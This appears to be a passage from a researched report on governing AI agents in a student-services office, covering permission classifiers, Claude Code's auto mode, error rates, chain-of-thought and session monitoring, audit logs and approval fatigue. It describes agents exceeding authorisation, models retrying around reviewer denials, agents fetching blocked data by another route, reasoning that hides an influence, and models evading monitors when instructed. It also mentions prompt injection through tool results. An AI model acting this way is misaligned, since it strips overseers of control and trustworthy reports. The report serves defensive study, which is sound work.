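where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. For a mid-sized open model, the researchers put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost nothing.

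The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which cuts average compute to roughly 0.055, an eighth of what the two-classifier design uses. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the larger classifier's at 45%. The combination did better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The reported compute overhead fell from about 23% to about 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen credit the first check, which uses little compute, but updated classifiers and a more efficient pipeline also contributed. Updating the second-stage classifier alone cut that stage's compute to a third. The 1% figure is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, while the month-long trial on live traffic used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

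Google DeepMind also runs probes on Gemini to detect attempts to use it for cyberattacks, according to *Exstill* (2026). The office rents its model and can't run probes on it, but it could build a cascade from text classifiers. A small model would read every draft, and a larger one would read only the drafts that the small model flags.

### How Claude Code's auto mode judges actions

Claude Code was designed to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of those decisions. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

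1. The system allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with actions the user has already permitted. It suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, since programmers can review them through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

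The first tier is based on the assumption that reading is harmless, which suits source code better than student files. In the office, looking up the wrong record is already a privacy breach, so the lookup tool would belong in the third tier or under a fixed rule.

The classifier is a language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, that follows written instructions. Some of these are the same for every user and require it to judge an action by its effect rather than by how the command looks. If the agent writes and then runs a script, for example, the classifier checks what the script does. Users can edit three other parts of the instructions, which describe the systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. The default list has more than twenty blocked actions, such as deleting data irreversibly, switching off logs, sending data to a service the user never named and skipping a required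 review.

The classifier checks the action against this list, then against the exceptions, and finally determines whether the user authorised it. Its instructions define authorisation narrowly, so a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't authorised a change.

The classifier checks each action in up to two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, the second stage gives the same model the same material but asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

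### Why the classifier doesn't read everything

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's own prose because the agent might give a persuasive but wrong justification, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The system also removes tool results because injected instructions arrive in them. If a planted file leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent there.

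Anthropic also found that adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When given only tool calls, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Because its view is limited, the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the office, it would read the draft's sentence about the flatmate, since the draft is part of the tool call, but it couldn't tell that she had written in confidence. It would never receive the student's full record, though. Anthropic limited the classifier's view for security, but an office could also value the limit for privacy.

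The design depends on clearly separating the user's instructions from the material the agent reads. In Claude Code, what the programmer types is distinct from a web page the agent reads, but in the office, the student's email is both a request and untrusted text from outside. If the runtime labels incoming mail as a user message, a stranger's email could count as authorisation. It would be safer to give the classifier the staff's standing instructions as the user's words, and to provide the sender's verified identity separately.

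When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the classifier first checks the assignment, because the second agent will treat it as a user's order. Before the results go back to the first agent, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason as a tool result, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After a false positive, the agent therefore usually has to make one more attempt rather than abandon the whole task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

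The limit on refusals matters because agents don't always accept them. OpenAI tested what its models do immediately after a reviewing model in Codex denies a request. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating something very similar. GPT-6 Astra never did so in this test, though OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

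In the office there is usually no user waiting. The student sent her email and went back to the hospital. If the agent stops after three refusals, she won't hear anything before Thursday's exam, so the system needs to pass her email to a member of staff.

### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents to measure false positives. It also tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

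| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overrule a block, so it lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Let *f*₁ and *m*₁ be the first stage's false positive and false negative rates. Let *f*₂ be the share of wrongly flagged actions that the second stage still blocks, and *m*₂ the share of correctly flagged actions that it lets through. Then for the whole system

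*f* = *f*₁ · *f*₂ and *m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂.

With Anthropic's figures, *f*₂ is about 5%, so the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also loses some correct blocks, because *m*₂ is about 11% for overeager actions and 4% for data theft.

Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how common harmful calls are. If these rates held for the office's 10,000 calls, ten of them harmful, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless calls and catch nine harmful ones. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless calls and catch eight harmful ones. Adding the second stage lets one more harmful call through, but staff can realistically review about 48 blocked calls, not 860. An office that worried mainly about irreversible emails might still use only the first stage for sending email and both stages for everything else.

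The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, because each case came from a session where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The unnoticed actions may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a related request as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrote the project's shared history, which the user had never agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

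The same mistake could happen in the office. The student writes "please sort this out with my department", and the agent forwards her whole email, including the news about her father. She asked it to contact the department, but she may not have agreed to share the reason. A busy clerk could get this wrong too.

### Later changes and outside tests

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. By November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that run without a user, agents built with Anthropic's developer kit, and the configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. A university that built its own agent with that kit would have to turn on auto mode.

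Anthropic now also gives the classifier the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, now fall into a category that the classifier is never meant to approve, even if the user asks. The system still removes the agent's own account of what it is doing. The new information consists of facts that a program can look up, and relying on such facts also made the fixed rules in the office reliable.

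Some of these changes followed a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though that figure also includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic beforehand. In a separate study, which mainly compared auto mode with 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands.

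Independent researchers have reported much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests whose aim was clear but whose limits were not, such as one to clean up old files that didn't say which ones. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the reason was the second tier, edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checked. These edits made up more than a third of the actions, and agents often edited a file to get the same effect when the usual command wasn't available. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

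Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their study also predates the August changes. But a student who writes "can you sort this out?" is making the same kind of ambiguous request, so the office should probably expect results between the two.

Fair tests of overeager behaviour are hard to write. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that if a test prompt spells out what the agent may do, the agent can match the text instead of working out the limits itself. The paper also notes that companies' own tests cover one product on a closed set of cases.

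Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, asked instead how many unneeded actions a defence would allow if the agent tried them. They took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, the collection of test tasks that Kekatos and colleagues also used, and generated calls that the tasks didn't require. They weighted each call by how much harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible lookup to 27 for an irreversible payment. The table compares auto mode with four other defences, all using Claude Sonnet 5 to make the decisions.

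| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |

Auto mode left about three times as much open as the others, but it refused far fewer legitimate calls. That fits its purpose, since Anthropic built it to stop dangerous actions rather than every unnecessary one. Checking a bank balance without needing to, for example, is not dangerous. In an office that handles student records, an unnecessary lookup is itself a problem, so the stricter defences might be a better choice for the lookup tool there.

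Sharma and colleagues couldn't test auto mode separately from Claude Code, so they wrote each call into the agent's system prompt and recorded what happened. The comparison is approximate because the agent sometimes didn't make the call and the classifier had no earlier calls to consider. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This shows that the classifier gives a lot of weight to anything it treats as the user's words, so it matters how the office's runtime labels incoming mail.

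Another approach is to decide what an agent may do before it starts. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a classifier reads the task and removes permissions the task doesn't seem to need. A small trained model, RoBERTa-large, removed at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku given a few examples. The small model generally left less risk, but Haiku was better for deployers who wanted more than 84% of tasks to run without help. The small model's most serious errors included granting database access too freely, which would worry the student office most.

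### Monitoring whole sessions

Suppose the gate blocks the agent's request for another student's record. The agent then searches the mailbox for that student's name, finds an old message with the same details, and puts them into a draft. Each step might pass if checked on its own, but a monitor that reads the whole sequence can detect that the agent got the blocked details another way.

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how OpenAI monitors its own coding agents. A language model receives the full record of each session, including the conversation, chain of thought, tool calls and results, and assesses whether the agent's actions matched what the user wanted. The system runs in the background, so it can detect a problem quickly but doesn't make each action wait for approval.

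In September 2026 OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this requires significant compute. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that institutions with smaller budgets monitor their riskiest deployments closely and others lightly. For the office, that could mean reviewing the full sequence only in sessions where the agent opened a record and then wrote to someone other than the student.

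### Reading the chain of thought

An agent's chain of thought can show why it did something, which is often unclear from its actions alone. If the agent mentions the flatmate in a reply, it may have been careless or it may have followed a planted instruction. The reply would be the same either way, but the reasoning before it might reveal which happened, and the office would need a different fix for each. Auto mode ignores this reasoning by design. Anthropic sees checking actions and reading the reasoning as complementary, because a check on actions can stop an agent that hides its intentions, while a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch bad intentions behind harmless-looking actions.

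OpenAI measures how much the reasoning helps. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. For example, the researchers may slip a hint into the task and ask the monitor whether the hint affected the answer. The monitor reads only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score is based on the square of the geometric mean of two rates, the share of true cases it detects and the share of false cases it correctly clears. With *m* as the false negative rate and *f* as the false positive rate, that is

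(1 − *m*) · (1 − *f*).

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that could see only actions, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier.

GPT-6 Astra did worse on this measure than GPT-5.6 Sol. At most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chain of thought gave a monitor less useful information, and a monitor that could read everything also did worse. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra often writes very little before it acts, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared longer chains of similar length.

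The gap remained in one set of health questions. The researchers added a patient's opinion to the prompt, which changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Even a monitor that read this reasoning closely would have had trouble detecting the opinion's influence.

Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor. Part of this reflects a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Other parts came from flaws in the tests, or from Astra being worse at hiding violations it still committed.

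OpenAI also tested how well its models can control their own reasoning, for instance by writing it entirely in lower case when told to. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. This gives developers less reason to assume that Astra couldn't hide things from a monitor, though it isn't evidence that Astra does so in normal use. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, mainly against monitors that read only its reasoning and almost never against a sensitive monitor that read the whole session.

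OpenAI says that it won't accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an outside commentary on the system card, considers it very likely that this kind of monitoring will no longer work in a year. That is only a prediction, but a deployer still shouldn't make the chain of thought its only safeguard. The office has another reason not to, because its provider may return only part of the reasoning or none of it.

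Whole-session monitoring is also the most intrusive option for the people whose information is in the mailbox. Auto mode's classifier would judge the agent's reply without receiving the student's record or the flatmate's original message. A monitor that reads everything would receive both, along with the news about the father. To spot patterns across separate requests, an outside company running the monitor would also have to keep some of this material for a while.

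## What should a log of an agent's work contain?

After a session ends, the office can answer a complaint like the flatmate's only from its records. The log needs to show what the agent read and sent, who or what allowed each step, and on whose authority the agent acted.

### One entry, with and without personal data

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and lists what to record for each call: its purpose, the authority behind it, the tool's inputs and outputs, the policy decision, and links to the steps that led there. The table applies this list to one call by the student-services agent, with invented names. The agent attaches the deferral form to its reply to the student, so the gate's rule on attachments sends the call to a member of staff.

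| Field | In full | With references |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 November 2026, 09:14:31 | Same |
| Session | Session 2093, step 4 | Same |
| Person who asked | Maya Lind, m.lind@uni.example, student 4417 | Person P-81 |
| Agent | Student-services agent, version 3.2, acting for the student-services office | Same |
| Model | Requested "model-x"; answered by "model-x-2026-08" | Same |
| Instruction | Office instructions, version 12; Maya's email: "Can I postpone Thursday's exam? My father is in hospital." | Office instructions, version 12; text T-501 |
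| Tool | Send | Same |
| Arguments | To m.lind@uni.example: "I'm sorry to hear about your father. Your flatmate Jo has also told us she is worried. Please return the attached form." Deferral form attached | To the address of P-81: text T-502. Deferral form attached |
| Policy decision | Ask, under the attachment rule, policy version 7 | Same |
| Approver | Ruth Adeyemi, at 09:14:52 | Staff member S-3, at 09:14:52 |
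| Result | Mail server accepted the message at 09:14:53 | Same |

The entry includes version numbers because the office may rewrite its instructions after a mistake, and an investigator needs the old ones. It names two models because a general model name can later point to a newer version. It records the decision separately from the result because an approved call can still fail. The investigator can use the session number to find step 1, the mailbox search, and see that the agent retrieved Jo's email.

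To use the right-hand version, the office keeps a second store that links P-81 to Maya and T-502 to the text. Fewer people can open this store. An investigator can follow the whole session and see that Ruth approved the reply 21 seconds after the agent proposed it. The investigator opens T-502 only if the complaint requires it. The office can delete the text later and keep the entry.

The references should be random rather than hashes of the student numbers. A hash function turns any text into a short string that is always the same for the same text, and there are only 10,000 four-digit numbers, so anyone could quickly hash them all and find the match. Even with random references, the entry isn't anonymous, because the office can reverse them and someone who knows when Maya wrote could pick her out. The entry also still shows how fast Ruth works.

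### A shared format for traces

The most widely discussed shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its operation. The format's basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model. Linked spans form a trace. Shared conventions fix the field names so that one company's tools can read another's traces.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers several rows of the table above. It has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. Its tables for agent operations have no fields for the person who asked, the policy decision or the approver, so the office would have to add them.

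Recording the text of messages and standing instructions is optional. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. An office that kept the default settings would have a fairly private log, but couldn't use it to answer the flatmate, because it wouldn't contain the text of the reply.

The conventions are also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative-AI part, which was still marked as in development in May 2026. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so anyone searching an archive that spans the change has to look under both names. In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository, and a notice on the old page (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*) directs readers there. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository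 had no official release by 21 August. Both accounts of the timetable come from companies that sell related software, though OpenTelemetry's own page has the same "development" label.

So a university can adopt the format but shouldn't assume that two products advertised as following it will match. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, lists silent failures as one reason engineers should care about the standard. If a tool records the agent's version under a non-standard name, a search for the standard name returns no results and no error. Wang adds that spans appear only if the agent's software emits them, and that they don't expose a model's private reasoning.

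Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format to build in privacy from the start, including rules for who may read a trace and how long it is kept. OpenTelemetry leaves those decisions to whoever runs the system.

### What a hash chain can and can't prove

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake in it. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *H* is a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output, each entry gets the value

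*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

starting from a fixed *h*₀. Each value depends on the entry and, through the previous value, on every entry before it.

Suppose the term's log has 10,000 entries and somebody removes Ruth's approval from entry 4,000. When an auditor recomputes the chain, the value for that entry no longer matches the stored one. However, the person who removed the approval could recompute and replace all the values from entry 4,000 onwards in well under a second, and the log would look consistent. The chain therefore reveals such a rewrite only if a copy of a recent value is kept where the editor can't change it. If the office sends the latest value to the university's auditors every evening, a rewritten chain won't match the value they hold. Entries made since the last evening can still be changed without detection.

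The agent shouldn't be able to write to the log either. Surapani and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. They also cite a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that identifies the integrity of audit trails as a gap and calls for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. In the office, the gateway that makes the decisions could write the entries, as in AEGIS, and the agent would have no access to them.

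If the chain covers the full text, personal data is hard to delete, because removing the line about Maya's father breaks the chain just as a forgery would. The entry can instead hold a reference, T-502, and a hash of the text combined with a long random number. The office stores the text and the number elsewhere. While both exist, anyone with access to them can check that the text is unaltered. After the office deletes them, the chain can still be verified, but nobody can work back from the hash to the text.

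A chain can't show whether every event reached the log. If the agent starts a background process that sends mail without passing the gate, the log has no entry for it, and the chain still verifies. OpenTelemetry (2026) makes the same point about dashboards, which look the same whether nothing has happened or a system has stopped reporting. The practical remedy is to compare the log with other systems' records. If the agent's log has 2,500 sends for the term and the mail server has 2,503, three sends are missing from the log and someone needs to find them.

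The chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, either. If faulty software records an approval that Ruth never gave, the chain preserves the false entry just as it would a real one. Having Ruth sign her approvals with a cryptographic key would partly help. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that the holder of a key signed something and proving that a person understood and intended the effect. The first is routine, but the second is an open problem, especially when someone approves a general goal and the agent picks the steps. Ruth's signature would show that she released the reply, but not that she had read the sentence about Jo.

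### Was it the employee or the agent?

All of this assumes the agent has its own identity. Suppose Ruth built the agent and connected it to her own accounts. The records system then logs "r.adeyemi opened record 4417" whether she or the agent opened it. Ruth could be blamed when the agent opens the wrong student's file, and she could blame the agent if she looked up a neighbour's daughter out of curiosity.

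Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* summarises data on workplace AI agents published in November 2026 by Nudge Security, a company that monitors which AI tools its customers' employees use. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms. Some platforms give each agent its own account, but often the agent uses the access of the employee who set it up, or a connection that a whole team shares. When an agent uses an employee's access, its actions appear in the organisation's logs as the employee's. The agent may also keep that access after the employee moves to another job.

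These are a vendor's figures about its own customers, and the vendor benefits if buyers take the problem seriously. The summary also reports that agents often run on an employee's access, but gives no percentage.

There is little independent evidence. Pirch and colleagues confirm the arrangement in one family of products. Agents in the style of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, need their users' account credentials to act for them. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their environments. They infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments. That seems too strong, because the other 72% would include any organisation that can trace actions in most but not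 all of its systems. The attack on Hugging Face is firmer evidence of a related problem, the difficulty of identifying the organisation behind an agent, but it is a single case.

A simple first step towards a fix is to give the agent its own account and have each entry record separately who asked, which agent acted and for whom. For Maya's email, these are a student, the student-services agent and the office. The problem would return if several agents shared one account.

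Logging gets harder when agents pass work to one another. Surapani and colleagues describe calls in which every agent has a valid identity but the link to the person's original request has been lost, for example because an agent in the middle summarised the task. They consider this more dangerous than a call with no valid identity, because it passes every formal check. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard for recording where data came from includes an "acted on behalf of" relation, which can represent the whole chain within one organisation. When the chain crosses organisations, each organisation usually verifies only its own part. The NIST paper notes that companies' audit systems were not designed for delegation among several agents.

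### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A university that builds its own agent could therefore be both provider and deployer.

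The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed high-risk fields, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Education is one of the listed high-risk fields, but the list covers only systems that decide on admission, assess learning, determine the level of education someone should receive or watch for cheating in exams. Surapani and colleagues also cite an exemption in Article 6(3) for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. These rules almost certainly cover an agent that ranks applicants for a course, but probably not one that explains the deferral form.

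Even for a high-risk agent, the Act wouldn't determine most of the fields in the table. It specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the period of use and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, it requires that people can trace what the system did but leaves the log's design open. The non-binding frameworks that Surapani and colleagues review, including Singapore's for AI agents, also call for traceability without giving technical details.

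### Logging everything, a sample or the riskiest sessions

The simplest policy is to keep everything. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that this becomes impractical for an organization such as a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, because it would have to store and process every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents. Their examples don't include a price. A small office would have little trouble storing a full log. If each of the term's 2,500 sessions produced half a megabyte of text, the log would total about 1.25 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

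Network security offers the precedent for sampling. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how that industry moved to recording, for instance, one packet of data in every thousand. This works well for estimating what typical traffic looks like. It works badly for finding out what happened to one person. With ten harmful calls among 10,000, a random sample that keeps a fraction *q* of calls contains at least one of them with probability

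1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

| Share of calls kept | Chance of keeping at least one of ten harmful calls | Chance of keeping all four calls of a given session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column improves greatly if the office samples whole sessions. If it keeps one session in ten, it has a one-in-ten chance of having the flatmate's, which is still low.

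The timing of the decision about what to keep also matters. OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation type, provider, model and server address available at the start of each span for sampling decisions. None of these would distinguish a harmless reply from the one that mentions Jo. A system that holds each session briefly and decides at the end can use more information, such as whether the gate refused a call or whether the agent opened a record and then wrote to an outside address.

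Srikumar and Nguyen's advice to watch the riskiest deployments most closely applies to logs too, so an agent that checks loan applications would get a more detailed log than one that summarises meetings. They say engineering budgets currently drive these choices. Surapani and colleagues mention the similar option of keeping full records of where data came from for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This keeps more of what an investigator is likely to need, but somebody has to predict which sessions will need investigating. Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring on the grounds that designers can't foresee every failure, and neither can whoever assigns the tiers. For example, Maya's reply went to her own university address, and without the attachment it would have broken no rule and been assigned to the lowest tier.

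The strongest reason not to log everything, at least in this office, is the harm a thief could do with the log. The mailbox and the student records are in separate systems with separate access rules, but a full log combines them in one file, sorted by student. Pirch and colleagues note that sensitive data can appear in an agent's intermediate messages even when no user was meant to see it, and a full log keeps those messages too. So the disability adjustment that a filter removed from a reply may still be in the log of the query that returned it.

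Logs can also contain working credentials. Nudge Security found that pasted text or uploaded files made up 18% of the prompt activity it observed, and warned that these can include access keys. Someone who steals a log containing a key can also use the systems that the key opens. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 attackers took access tokens that customers had granted to Drift's AI chat tool and used them to extract data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. Those tokens didn't come from a log, but a log that stores tokens would be just as useful to a thief. Investigators lose almost nothing if credentials are removed before an entry is written, since the account's name is enough to show which access the agent used.

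A sensible compromise would be for the office to keep the version with references for every call. It could also store the text of all sessions for perhaps two months, and for a year where the gate asked or refused or somebody complained, within whatever limits privacy law sets. For the records query, the log needs only the record's number and the names of the fields returned, because the records system already holds the values. If somebody complained after three weeks, the office would still have the full text of any reply. After six months, it would still have the text of the reply to Maya, because the gate asked about it. For a reply that the gate allowed without asking, the office would know when the agent sent it and under which rule, but not what it said.

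## How well do people handle approvals and alerts?

In the example log, the gate held the reply to Maya because it had an attachment, and Ruth released it 21 seconds later with the sentence about Jo still in it. The gate applied its rule correctly, but passing a call to a person helps only if that person notices what is wrong with it. That is hard when nearly everything they see is fine. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Alert fatigue is the same problem among staff who review warnings.

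### One dangerous command among many routine ones

Anthropic measured approval fatigue in 2026 with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

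The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, the classifier in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers in this table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
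| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column suggests that a person would add little as a backup for a classifier. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too, although six cases are too few to be sure.

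Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the student-services office required approval for every reply, its 2,500 emails over a twelve-week term would come to about 42 per working day, so a single reviewer would be close to 50 prompts by the end of each day.

These figures have several limitations. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have clicked more freely than they would at work. The fall from 17% to 5% could also partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click without reading get there sooner. The study counted only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored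 100%. A full comparison would also need the rate at which people refuse harmless commands. The software developer Simon Willison also notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the flagged sessions aren't typical of all sessions. Still, the result is consistent with the experiment. People who approve long runs of commands probably miss most of the bad ones. The study doesn't show how often a clerk would miss a bad sentence in an email.

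### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans but click through permission prompts.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself. If one command in 10,000 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.99% of commands. A 3% rejection rate would then mean that users refuse far more commands than are dangerous, perhaps because they changed their minds or wanted something done differently. The approval rate shows inattention only if it stays high for commands that people ought to refuse. In the experiment, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. They refused the other 13.6%, compared with 3% for ordinary prompts, which suggests that people are four or five times as likely to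 refuse a dangerous command as a typical one, and so read some of the text but not nearly enough. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people.

The 39% may also reflect users rejecting plans because they preferred a different approach, without seeing any danger. Anthropic planted a dangerous step only in prompts, so its test can't show whether people check plans better than prompts. That would require planting the same step in both and comparing how often people catch it.

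Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so the users in those sessions had stopped reviewing individual commands.

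The student-services office could ask staff to approve plans, for example "answer these twelve deferral requests with the standard form". This would cut the number of decisions, but it wouldn't have protected Jo, because the problem was in one draft, not in the plan. A better prompt would show Ruth why the system stopped the message, such as "this reply mentions someone other than the student", and highlight the sentence. To learn whether a 21-second approval involves any checking, the office could also plant an occasional faulty draft, with the staff's knowledge, and count how many get through.

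### Why most alerts are false

Permission prompts arrive one at a time, while someone is waiting. Alerts usually arrive in a queue, and the length of the queue depends mainly on harmless calls. Suppose a large organisation's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier checks every call and sends each one it flags to a person. Using the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode in March, 17% false negatives and 0.4% false positives, the day looks like this:

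- harmful calls: 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10;
- real alerts: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3;
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400;
- share of alerts that are real: 8.3 / 408.3 ≈ 2%.

Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that an analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift. At that pace, 408 alerts a day would take 14 to 20 people. At 25 alerts per eight-hour shift, each alert takes about 19 minutes and all 408 take about 131 hours, or 16 hours for every real alert. Prophet Security sells security software, so it has a reason to make human review look slow, but even at five minutes an alert, the queue would take 34 hours a day. At Ruth's 21 seconds an alert, one person could clear it in about 2.4 hours but would probably notice little.

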